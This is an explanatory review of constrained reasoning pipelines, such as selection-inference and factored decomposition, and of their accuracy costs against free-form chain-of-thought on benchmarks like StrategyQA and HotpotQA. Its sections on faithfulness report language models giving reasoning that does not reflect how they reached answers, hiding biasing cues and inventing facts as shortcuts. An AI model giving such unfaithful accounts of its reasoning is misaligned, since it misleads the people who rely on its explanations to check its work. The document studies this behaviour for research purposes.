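# Accuracy losses of constrained reasoning pipelines on commonsense and open-ended tasks

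## What constrained reasoning pipelines are and how their accuracy is compared

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer hard questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps. A constrained reasoning pipeline restricts what the model may see or write at each step, so that the final answer has to come from the stated steps. Researchers build these systems mainly to check how a model reached its answer. The restrictions often help on logic puzzles and arithmetic, but they often lower accuracy on commonsense questions, questions that combine several facts, and matters of judgment.

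Requiring a particular output format, such as a one-word answer or a table, does not make a pipeline constrained, because the model can still reach its answer by any method.

### Free-form chain-of-thought and faithful reasoning

The usual alternative is free-form chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in ordinary language before it answers, in one pass and with the whole question in view. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted this reasoning by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the reasoning is that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so it would float. Wei and colleagues called the written steps a window into the model's behaviour,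 but said that the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

A model's reasoning steps come before its answer on the page, but they may not cause it. The model may already lean towards an answer once it has processed the question, in which case the steps only justify it. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the steps make a difference to the answer, that the answer dep ​end on them, and that they leave out no critical cause. The steps do not have to mention every internal operation. They also do not have to be good reasoning, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

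Sometimes a model's answer visibly doesn't follow from its written steps. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) reprint a chain about a boy who sells toy sets to buy video games. The steps add up dollar amounts to reach $200, but the next sentence states that he has 0 sets left, a number that appears nowhere in the working (the right answer is 2). More often the mismatch is hidden. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the answer options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

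A more direct test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains short after each sentence and asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer at that point. The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This suggests that the model's answers to the science questions were mostly determined before it wrote any reasoning.

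*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) found a similar spread with a different intervention. For questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly, the researchers corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. On grade-school maths problems, the model silently ignored the corruption in 94.5% of cases and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 40.9%. The number of errors classed as silently ignored rather than openly corrected depended on the instructions given to the labelling model, but the number classed as followed did not.

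There is also evidence on the other side. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced a model's internal activity at a stated step with activity from a run in which that step had a different value. Qwen3-4B's final answer changed to match the new value in 76.9% of cases. The tasks were chains of look-ups over invented words, so the model had to work through the steps because it could not recall the answer from training. Commonsense questions are nearly the opposite, because a model has often seen the relevant facts, and sometimes the answer itself, before.

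In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much models relied on connections that their written steps did not express, and found that this reliance was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was correct. A developer who wants the written steps to determine the answer therefore cannot pick the most accurate model and trust its chains. One response is to build a system that can derive its answer only from those steps.

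### Three ways to constrain the steps

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the StrategyQA test set. Most people answer the title question by comparing dates. Aristotle died in 322 BC and laptops appeared around 1980, so the answer is no. The question doesn't mention dates, and Geva and colleagues call such questions implicit because the plan for answering them needs words that the question does not contain. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" requires the same steps but states them explicitly. A literal plan for the implicit version would look for a laptop in a list of items Aristotle used, and it would fail because no reference work holds such a list.

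With free-form chain-of-thought, a model can choose the comparison, recall both dates and conclude "no" in a single sentence, while the constrained designs separate these steps.

Selection-inference repeatedly picks statements from a supplied text and draws one new statement from those alone. In the original system, described in *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), the part that draws the conclusion never sees the question. For example, if the text contained "Aristotle died in 322 BC" and "The first laptops appeared around 1980", the system would pick both and infer that Aristotle died before laptops existed. A follow-up paper, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), stresses that the selecting part can choose only from the supplied statements and so cannot invent facts. This restriction also prevents it from adding a fact that the text lacks.

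Factored decomposition splits a question into subquestions, has the model answer each in a separate context, and then combines the answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, isolate the subquestions so that a misleading cue in the original question, such as a user's suggested answer, does not reach them. If the question were whether Aristotle used a laptop, one copy of the model would answer "When did Aristotle live?" and another "When was the laptop invented?", and neither would see the original question. The researchers also tried a looser variant, chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one shared context.

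In formal translation, a model turns the question into code or logic, and a solver computes the answer from it. A solver is a deterministic program, such as an interpreter for Datalog, a small language for stating facts and rules. In the Aristotle example, the model would write down the two dates and a rule that the answer is "yes" only if the laptop came first, and the solver would return "no".

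Lyu and colleagues use this last design, which an earlier version of their paper calls "faithful-by-construction". The phrase is accurate for the solver, which contains no facts about Greek philosophers and can only execute the program it receives, but not for the model that wrote the program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage stays opaque, and in principle a model could settle on "no" first and pick dates to fit. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in models trained to reason at length, points out that symbolic translation avoids unfaithful reasoning on structured tasks but does not carry over to open-ended reasoning, where there may be no workable translation.

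### The test sets

StrategyQA contains 2,780 yes/no questions that don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them. Each comes with a human-written breakdown into steps, about 2.9 on average. Geva and colleagues answered a sample of 100 questions themselves, with access to Wikipedia, and got 87% right. They tried to exclude questions with no definite answer, such as whether a hamburger counts as a sandwich, so the dataset barely tests vague questions. Expert reviewers agreed with the official answer for 94 of 100 sampled questions, disagreed with two, and found the other four ambiguous or impossible to settle.

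HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one place. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use only its yes/no questions, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice questions on elementary science. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Three other datasets test how well a model infers what a text does not state. CosmosQA contains short everyday narratives with questions about likely causes, effects and motives that are left unstated. QuAIL pairs longer passages with multiple-choice questions. The passage answers some of these directly, others require outside knowledge, and the rest are unanswerable. In e-SNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset also includes human-written explanations.

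### The accuracy gap and coverage

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of free-form chain-of-thought minus that of the constrained pipeline, in percentage points, measured on the same questions and, where possible, with the same model. A positive gap means that the constraints lower accuracy. If the two methods run on different models, the gap also reflects the difference between the models.

Pipelines raise a complication that free-form reasoning mostly avoids: they sometimes return nothing. A translated program may contain a syntax error, for example, and then the solver cannot run it. Coverage is the share of questions for which a pipeline returns any answer. If c is coverage, a is accuracy on the answered questions and g is the average credit for each unanswered one, then overall accuracy is

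A = c·a + (1 − c)·g

The value of g depends on how the experimenter chooses to handle unanswered questions. It is 0 if they count as wrong, and 0.5 if they are yes/no questions and the experimenter fills in random guesses. Some researchers use free-form chain-of-thought to answer them instead, and g is then that method's accuracy on those questions.

In an invented test of 100 yes/no questions, the pipeline answers 80 and gets 64 of those right, so c = 80/100 = 0.8 and a = 64/80 = 0.8. Free-form chain-of-thought gets 63 of the same 80 right and 12 of the 20 that the pipeline left blank, for a total of 75.

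| Treatment of the 20 blanks | g | Pipeline accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0 | 64% | +11 points |
| Guess at random | 0.5 | 74% | +1 point |
| Use free-form chain-of-thought | 0.6 | 76% | −1 point |

The pipeline's output is the same in every row, but the first figure makes the constraints look very harmful to accuracy and the last makes them look slightly helpful. Scoring unanswered questions as coin flips instead of giving them zero credit always adds (1 − c)/2 to the score, which is ten points here. With a free-form fallback, both methods get the same result on the questions the pipeline leaves blank, so the overall gap is the gap on the answered questions multiplied by c. A pipeline that answers very few questions will then score almost the same as free-form chain-of-thought, however accurate its own answers are.

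In published results too, the gap can depend on how questions the solver cannot run are scored. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) tested a translation pipeline on analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. With GPT-4, the solver could run only 32.6% of the translations and got 60.0% of those right. The pipeline used free-form chain-of-thought as the fallback for the rest and scored 43.04%, 8 points above the 35.06% that chain-of-thought scored on the whole set. More than half of the pipeline's right answers came from the fallback. If the questions the solver could not run had been counted as wrong, the pipeline would have scored about 19.6%, 15.5 points below chain-of-thought. Guessing at random among the five options on those questions would have raised its score to about 33%.

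Accuracy measured only on answered questions can also mislead, because the questions a pipeline answers may be the easier ones. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) gives a more informative comparison of translation systems by reporting coverage, accuracy on answered questions and overall accuracy separately. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) has the model translate each question ten times and takes a majority vote over the solver's results, excluding failed runs. This raises coverage because only one of the ten translations has to work, but a fair comparison would also let free-form chain-of-thought vote over ten attempts.

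A blank is also different from a verdict of "uncertain". Some logic test sets use that label when the premises prove neither the claim nor its opposite, so a solver that returns it has answered the question. StrategyQA has no such option. As *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) points out, a forced choice between two answers can hide whether a solver is wrong or lacks evidence.

Small accuracy gaps also call for caution because the test sets are small. Canoğlu and Qara compared their own hybrid pipeline with Logic-LM using five models on two hard logic sets of about 200 questions each. Their pipeline was more accurate in all ten comparisons, by around five points on average, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage became clear only when they averaged over the five models.

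## Selection-inference: reasoning only from supplied statements

Selection-inference splits each reasoning step between two calls to a language model. The first selects statements from the supplied text (the context), and the second draws a conclusion without seeing the question. Creswell and colleagues designed it this way so that the model could not guess an answer and then write steps to justify it.

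### How the pipeline works

The model does not write out the statements it selects. When Creswell and colleagues let it do so, it often made facts up, so they had it score each statement already in the context instead. The score is the log-probability of the statement as the next piece of text:

score(f) = Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | q, C, s, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of statement f, q is the question, C is the context, and s is what the model has already selected in this step. The prompt also includes five worked examples. The program adds the top-scoring statement to s and scores the context again, until it has, for instance, a rule and the one or two facts that the rule applies to.

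The second call contains only s and some examples of one-step conclusions. The program keeps the first sentence of the output, i, and adds it to the context C, so later steps can select i like any other statement. The original system repeats both calls a fixed number of times and uses the last conclusion as its answer.

Because questions differ in difficulty, the system in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* varies the number of reasoning steps. After each step, another language model, called the halter, receives the question and the newest conclusion and outputs whether they are enough for an answer. If they are, the halter then receives the conclusion and the answer options, without the question, and selects the option that best matches the conclusion. If the pipeline reaches its step limit first, it returns "Unknown", so its coverage can be below 100%.

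The same system also uses beam search to explore several chains of reasoning, because one bad selection can ruin a chain. It samples P possible next steps, and a separately trained model rates each by the probability it assigns to the word "correct". The system keeps the best B chains, samples P continuations for each, and repeats until all the remaining chains have halted. To train the rating model, the researchers made faulty versions of reference proofs by replacing a supporting statement with a random one.

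One of the test questions asks why a student's cold hands get warmer when he rubs them together. The context has four statements: friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other, a hand is an object, friction raises an object's temperature, and the student is rubbing his hands together. The pipeline then runs as follows:

1. It selects the statements about surfaces, hands and the student, and infers that friction will occur between the student's hands.
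2. It selects this new statement and the one about temperature, and infers that friction will warm the student's hands.
3. The halter matches this conclusion to the option that rubbing produces thermal energy through friction, which is correct.

Few people would bother to say that a hand is an object, but the context has to include this statement for the conclusion to follow strictly, because the rule about friction refers only to objects.

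### Results on closed logic tasks

Creswell and colleagues tested the original pipeline on ten tasks. Five came from bAbI, a collection of simple puzzles such as working out which room an apple is in after several people have moved around. The other five came from ProofWriter, which supplies artificial facts and rules ("all big things are rough") and a statement to prove or disprove. With a 7-billion-parameter model, selection-inference averaged 58.75% accuracy, 17.4 points higher than chain-of-thought at 41.32%. Chain-of-thought reached only 44.03% with a model 40 times larger.

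Part of this advantage probably comes from the scoring, since the chain-of-thought answers had to match the reference answer exactly. When the same small model chose among listed options without writing any reasoning, it scored 57.31%, almost as high as selection-inference.

The ProofWriter results are especially hard to compare. The researchers counted a statement as true if the pipeline derived it and as false otherwise, so a pipeline that derived nothing useful would still get about half the questions right. Selection-inference scored 57.93% on these tasks. Chain-of-thought scored 15.73%, far below chance, so it evidently did not benefit from the same default. If the overall figures are plain averages over the ten tasks, chain-of-thought must have averaged about 67% on the bAbI tasks and selection-inference about 60%, so selection-inference's overall advantage would come entirely from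 ProofWriter.

Later comparisons with larger models found much smaller gains. *DetermLR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with GPT-4 on five sets of logic problems, along with a majority vote over 16 separate chains of thought. The vote is a fairer comparison in terms of computation, because selection-inference averaged between 11 and 17 steps per question.

| Test set | Chain-of-thought | Vote over 16 chains | Selection-inference |
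|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (civil service exam questions) | 38.55% | 40.43% | 41.34% |
| ProofWriter | 67.41% | 69.33% | 70.67% |
| FOLIO (human-written logic problems) | 67.65% | 68.14% | 69.11% |
| PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) | 91.00% | 93.40% | 93.80% |
| Logical Deduction (ordering objects) | 73.33% | 74.67% | 76.33% |

Selection-inference is 1.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than a single chain, but only 0.4 to 1.7 points more accurate than a vote across chains. On FOLIO, its lead over the vote is two questions out of 204.

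Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *LAMBADA*, using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They were testing their own system, which works backwards from the statement to be proved. On the ProofWriter problems that needed the longest proofs, its accuracy was, in relative terms, 44% higher than chain-of-thought's and 56% higher than selection-inference's. Selection-inference was therefore about 92% as accurate as chain-of-thought (1.44/1.56). On the hardest PrOntoQA problems, the same calculation gives 64%.

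Kazemi and colleagues traced the poor results to selection. Every new conclusion lengthens the context, and the success rate fell as the number of statements to choose from grew. The pipeline also repeated conclusions. Among ProofWriter problems where it wrongly returned "unknown" after five steps, only 29% had five different conclusions, and in 7% all five were identical. Sun and colleagues' version averaged more than 17 steps on ProofWriter, which may have given it more chances to recover from repetition.

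Chain-of-thought was more accurate, but it often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 ProofWriter problems that the model had answered correctly this way and found a correct proof for only 28%. In 48%, it had made up facts or rules, which mostly served as shortcuts to the right answer.

### From logic puzzles to science questions

The tasks above are closed, meaning the context contains everything needed for the answer. Creswell and colleagues kept ten of an initial 50 tasks, and one of their criteria was that the context had to include the necessary information. StrategyQA was among the 50 but not the ten. It supplies no context, so selection-inference would have no statements to select from for a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

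Their results therefore do not show how the pipeline performs on commonsense questions. Sun and colleagues also chose problems that list their premises, but some of these still relied on unstated facts. One error they report is a failure to infer that school roommates are the same gender.

EntailmentBankQA, the test set used in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, is somewhat closer to everyday knowledge. It consists of four-option school science questions, 340 of them in the test portion. In Task 1, the context contains exactly the facts in the reference proof. Task 2 adds irrelevant facts.

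The most informative comparison is with the paper's "Proof Only + Halter" baseline, in which a model of the same size is given the question and writes the whole proof at once. The same halter then picks the answer, so the main difference is whether the model has access to the question and can write freely while it reasons.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference + halter | 72.4% | 55.9% |
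| Proof Only + Halter | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Selection-inference + halter + search | 83.2% | 72.9% |
| Proof Only + Halter + Search | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Reference proof + halter | 88.8% | 88.8% |

Without search, the constraints lower accuracy by 6.1 points on Task 1 and 4.4 on Task 2. With search, selection-inference is level on Task 1 and 3.3 points behind on Task 2. With only 340 questions, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance, and even the 6.1-point difference is slightly under two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

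The baseline with search also made up facts on 40% of the Task 2 problems, while selection-inference did so on almost none. Some of those facts may have been true and useful, since the model had learned plenty of science in training, but the comparison doesn't separate them from the false ones.

Selection-inference clearly beat the other two baselines. "Proof + Answer" was trained to write a proof followed by an answer, and "EntailmentWriter + Answer" is an earlier proof-writing system that the researchers extended to give answers. These are weak baselines, at least on Task 2, where "Proof + Answer" scored 7.8% and random guessing would score 25%. All the baselines are 7-billion-parameter models that the researchers trained to write proofs in a set style, and none uses modern free-form chain-of-thought.

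*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for larger models on 50 of the test questions. GPT-3 with chain-of-thought prompting reached 86% accuracy, and an early version of ChatGPT reached 92%. Both figures are higher than any selection-inference result in the table, but GPT-3 is 25 times larger than the model in that pipeline, so the difference is weak evidence of what the constraints do to accuracy. The larger models' reasoning was poor by the standards of a proof. Human judges accepted only 23.2% of GPT-3's steps and 38.3% of ChatGPT's as valid, with steps that merely repeated a premise counted as invalid.

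### Where the pipeline loses accuracy

The last row of the table shows that the halter is one source of error. Even with a perfect proof, it picked the wrong option 11.2% of the time.

One published trace shows how this can happen. The question is why fanning a wood fire makes it burn hotter, and the correct option is that fanning adds oxygen. The pipeline selected the right facts about oxygen, but its last conclusion was only that fanning makes the fire burn more quickly. The halter received that conclusion and the answer options, without the question or the earlier steps, and picked the option that fanning provides the energy to keep the fire going. A model given the whole chain could have used the sentence about oxygen.

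The halter can also choose the correct answer when the preceding reasoning doesn't support it. In another question, about the kind of air mass that forms over the ocean near the equator, the last conclusion was that the air would be warm. The halter correctly chose "moist and warm" over "dry and warm", although the conclusion did not mention moisture. The pipeline's structure limits what the halter can use, but does not guarantee that its answer follows from the conclusion.

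Selection is the other weak point, and Creswell and colleagues name it as the main source of failure in the original system. The inference step was almost perfect on ProofWriter once the researchers had trained a model for it. Inference is harder to judge on science questions, where a valid conclusion can be worded differently from the reference. An automatic similarity measure accepted 64% of the conclusions drawn from correct selections, but it can reject valid ones.

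### The wrong-context test

To check whether the systems relied on the supplied facts, the researchers gave them the context of a different question. Selection-inference with the halter answered 9.4% of the science questions correctly, down from 72.4% with the correct context. "Proof + Answer" still got 30.0% right, down from 64.6%, and EntailmentWriter got 23.0%.

The researchers attribute the baselines' remaining correct answers to chance or "cheating", meaning the use of knowledge from training. Chance alone could explain most of them, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Selection-inference can score below 25% because it can return "Unknown". The test is therefore good evidence that the pipeline rarely finds the right answer without the right facts, but only weak evidence that the baselines recalled much science.

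A similar test on ProofWriter removed the facts and left only the rules, which made a valid proof impossible. "Proof + Answer" still scored 61.2%, a drop of 4.3 points. It couldn't have learned the answers in training, because the problems are about invented people and animals, so it must have relied on patterns in the rules. Selection-inference correctly returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases.

Because selection-inference restricts the model to the supplied statements, a reader can trust that the answer depended on them. The same restriction is a drawback on commonsense questions. For example, someone who asks which animal has six legs but attaches a page about volcanoes by mistake would still want the correct answer, the fly. With free-form chain-of-thought, the model can ignore the page and use what it learned in training, but selection-inference is designed to prevent this.

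### Retrieving the context

The obvious remedy, finding the missing statements automatically, is harder than it looks from the EntailmentBankQA scores. The Task 1 context comes from the proof of the correct answer, whereas a retrieval system has to choose facts before the correct answer is known. For the question about six legs, the options are a spider, a fly, a lizard and a centipede. The context includes the facts that a fly is an insect and that insects have six legs, but nothing about the other three animals.

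Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. Creswell and colleagues tested plain language models, without selection-inference, on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The models averaged 13.62% with no context, 1.47% when the prompt included paragraphs with both relevant and irrelevant facts, and 35.55% when it included only the relevant facts, in compact form.

Hong and colleagues built retrieval into a pipeline called FAME, which turns each answer option into a statement and tries to prove it from a collection of science facts. At each step, a controller model chooses whether to retrieve more facts, combine some of the facts it has into a new conclusion, or stop. It can use a new conclusion as the next search query. As in selection-inference, the model that draws conclusions gets only the selected premises. FAME also looks ahead by trying out sequences of actions and scoring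 the resulting proofs, then chooses the option with the best-supported proof.

When Hong and colleagues supplied the facts, FAME scored 91.5% on Task 1 and 78.2% on Task 2, better than selection-inference on both. When it had to retrieve the facts, it scored 67.1%, which is 24.4 points below its Task 1 score. The system and the test questions were the same, so the drop comes from having to find the facts, including losing any hints in the supplied ones. The drop is far larger than the accuracy lost to the constraints in the "Proof Only + Halter" comparison.

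Retrieval kept the premises accurate. Human judges found all the facts in FAME's sampled proofs to be true and accepted 66.0% of its steps, well above the figures for GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the fact collection covers only school science, and Hong and colleagues note that it may not be enough for other questions.

### Generating the context

A model can also write the premises itself. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) starts from a possible answer and generates statements that would imply it. For the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, it generated the premises that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The same model then rates whether each premise is true and whether the claim follows from the premises.

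The score of a proof is the product of these ratings. If two premises each score 0.95 and the step from them to the claim scores 0.9, the proof scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81. The system keeps the proof only if its score exceeds the model's direct rating of the claim, and otherwise uses the direct rating. Longer proofs tend to score lower because each extra premise that scores below 1 reduces the product. The system can also try to prove a premise from further premises if that would raise the premise's score.

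With an 11-billion-parameter model, Entailer scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA, the same as when the model rated the answers directly. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, it scored 75.4%, against 74.1% for direct ratings. These results show that proofs from generated premises need not reduce accuracy compared with direct answers. Tafjord and colleagues did not run free-form chain-of-thought with the same model, so their results do not measure the accuracy gap between it and Entailer. They cite OpenBookQA scores of 88.4% for GPT-3 and 91.0% for PaLM with written reasoning, but those models are many times larger and their scores came from combining several attempts at each question.

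Model size may matter more than where the premises come from. When Hong and colleagues ran a 770-million-parameter version of Entailer on OpenBookQA, it scored 45.6%. FAME, which uses models of that size but retrieves its facts, scored 46.6%.

The equal totals for Entailer and direct rating on OpenBookQA hide many differences on individual questions. In 51 of the 500 questions, the direct rating was right and the proof led to a wrong answer, so the proofs must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Tafjord and colleagues examined these 51 cases:

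- In 33%, the model had accepted a false premise, such as that plants in a desert grow closer together to conserve water.
- In 20%, the question itself was at fault, for example because it was ambiguous or had more than one valid answer.
- In another 20%, a premise nearly repeated the claim, so the proof added almost nothing.
- In 10%, the conclusion simply did not follow.
- In 9%, the proof reasoned backwards. It concluded that cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and a fire can provide heat.
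- In 8%, the premises and the reasoning seemed sensible but the case was an exception. Seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside.

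## Factored decomposition: answering subquestions in isolation

Factored decomposition limits what a model sees while it answers each subquestion, whereas selection-inference limits which facts the model may use. Under factored decomposition, the model can still draw on anything it learned in training, so it can attempt a StrategyQA question that comes with no accompanying text. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this design with free-form chain-of-thought and chain-of-thought decomposition, using the same model and questions for all three.

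### The three stages

In the first stage, decomposition, the model reads the question and its answer options and writes a numbered list of subquestions. The prompt states that whoever answers the subquestions will not see the original question, so a phrase such as "the teacher" is unclear unless the subquestion specifies which teacher. A subquestion can contain a placeholder for the answer to an earlier one.

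In the second stage, the model answers every subquestion that has no unfilled placeholder, each in a new context. It can reason step by step and can reply "Unknown". The answers then go back to the decomposing context, where the model fills in placeholders and can reword or drop the remaining subquestions. The two stages alternate until the model signals that it has enough information.

In the third stage, recomposition, the model receives the original question, the options, and the subquestions with their answers, then picks an option.

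One worked example in the prompt is a question about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's career scoring leader. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

1. The model writes three subquestions: which player has the record, who is the wife of (answer 1), and what is the maiden name of (answer 2).
2. A fresh context answers the first with "LeBron James", and the second becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?"
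3. Another fresh context answers "Savannah James", and the third becomes "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?"
4. A third fresh context answers "Brinson".
5. In recomposition, the model chooses Brinson.

If the model had named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who held the record until 2023, in the first context, it would have looked up his wife instead in the second, and nothing in that second context would have revealed the mistake.

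Chain-of-thought decomposition produces much the same subquestions, but the model answers each one immediately after writing it, with the original question and options always in its context.

### What the format costs and what isolation costs

Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of four test sets. Their model was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, which Anthropic released in 2023. In the "no reasoning" column below, the prompt contained example questions with only their answers.

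| Test set | No reasoning | Free-form chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% | 4.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 3.4 |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 |

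Chain-of-thought decomposition uses subquestions without isolating them, so its results separate two possible causes of the 4.2-point gap. Writing the reasoning as subquestions and answers lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, while moving the subquestions into separate contexts lowers it by a further 3.8. On StrategyQA, the subquestion format alone was one point more accurate than free-form chain-of-thought, but isolating the subquestions then lowered accuracy by five points.

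Factored decomposition still beat answering without reasoning by 2.1 points on average, about a third of the gain from free-form chain-of-thought. The gain came mainly from HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions split naturally into parts. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 2.3 points below answering without reasoning, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

To judge the overall gap against sampling error, treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is

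SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The difference between 86.0% and 81.8% on 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 4.2-point gap is 2.8 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since both methods answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would probably give a smaller standard error. The 0.4-point difference for the format is indistinguishable from zero. On a single test set of 300 questions, the standard error is around three points, so the results cannot show whether isolation hurts more on science questions than on StrategyQA.

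The 3.8-point difference also reflects more than the effect of isolation. The recomposition prompt tells the model that the subanswers are definitely correct and that it should defer to them entirely, while the prompt for chain-of-thought decomposition only asks for the most likely answer. The factored model was therefore instructed not to overrule a bad subanswer, even when it could have done so from its own knowledge. On the other hand, the researchers chose the worked examples for factored decomposition first, revised them to fix failures they noticed, and then reused the same questions for the other methods, which probably favoured the factored version.

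In exchange, the final answer depended more on the written steps. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the steps, the answer changed on 33.6% of questions, compared with 9.6% for free-form chain-of-thought. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, compared with 21.3 points for chain-of-thought.

### How isolated subquestions fail

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe three recurring problems. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question. When such a subquestion went unanswered, the model sometimes repeated it unchanged instead of adding the missing context. Occasionally the subanswers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why. Its answer could still be right, but the written steps no longer determined it.

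In one published example, a TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires. The options are never, because vampires aren't real, at night, in dark places, or during a full moon. With factored decomposition, the subquestions asked what "common folklore and mythology" says about vampires. The subanswers were that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, and that the moon affects them. A final subquestion combined these answers and asked when to watch out. The model answered it in isolation with "During a new moon", which was not an option, and then chose "in dark places".

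Isolation explains part of this error, because a model that could see the options would have had little reason to propose a new moon. But the model also got the question wrong with chain-of-thought decomposition. It stated that vampires are fictional, then asked about their habits in mythology and chose "at night". In both runs, the model wrote down the fact that answers the question and then asked too many more subquestions.

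A side experiment suggests how much context the subquestions can lose. The researchers used prompts in which a user describes their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. The model's answers disagreed with the user's view 4.7% of the time with free-form chain-of-thought and 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition. The researchers attribute the difference to badly phrased subquestions, which left the model unable to infer what the user believed, so it may not reflect more independent judgement.

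### The same comparison with a newer model

Results from one 2023 model may not generalize. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on nine newer models in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using 1,433 questions from six multi-hop test sets. The models answered from memory, without passages to consult.

The researchers checked every decomposition by hand and gave all the models the same subquestions, so a bad split could not cause an error. In the shared condition, each model received the whole list of subquestions and answered them in one context. In the isolated condition, it answered one subquestion at a time without access to the original question or any other step, and a last call assembled the final answer. In the direct condition, it answered the original question.

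The direct condition is a weak baseline for most of the models because the prompt asks for a one-line answer with minimal prose. GPT-5.1, a late-2025 OpenAI model, is an exception because the researchers set its reasoning effort to "medium", which made it reason privately before answering. Its direct accuracy is therefore fairly close to what free-form chain-of-thought would give.

| Test set | Direct | Shared subquestions | Isolated subquestions |
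|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.5% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 86.9% | 82.2% |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| FRAMES | 72.3% | 72.1% | 65.9% |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |
| All 1,433 questions | 72.1% | 72.2% | 67.7% |

The last row weights each test set by its number of questions. In that row, the subquestion format makes no difference and isolation lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points, which closely matches the 2023 result. The standard error of the difference between the direct and isolated conditions is about 1.7 points. Isolation lowered accuracy most on MuSiQue and FRAMES and almost not at all on Bamboogle, a set of hand-written two-step questions.

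Since the subquestions were sound, the loss must come from how the model answered or combined them. One likely cause is that the isolated prompt asks for answers of one to three words. Suppose the first subquestion is who composed a film score, and the answer is "John Williams". The next subquestion might be "When was John Williams born?" Nothing in a fresh context shows whether this means the composer or the classical guitarist, whereas a shared context would still include the question about the film score.

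Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were less accurate with isolated subquestions than with shared ones on all six test sets, but Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate on all six. A small model may have trouble answering a whole list of subquestions in one reply, particularly as the shared prompt also required a strict data format.

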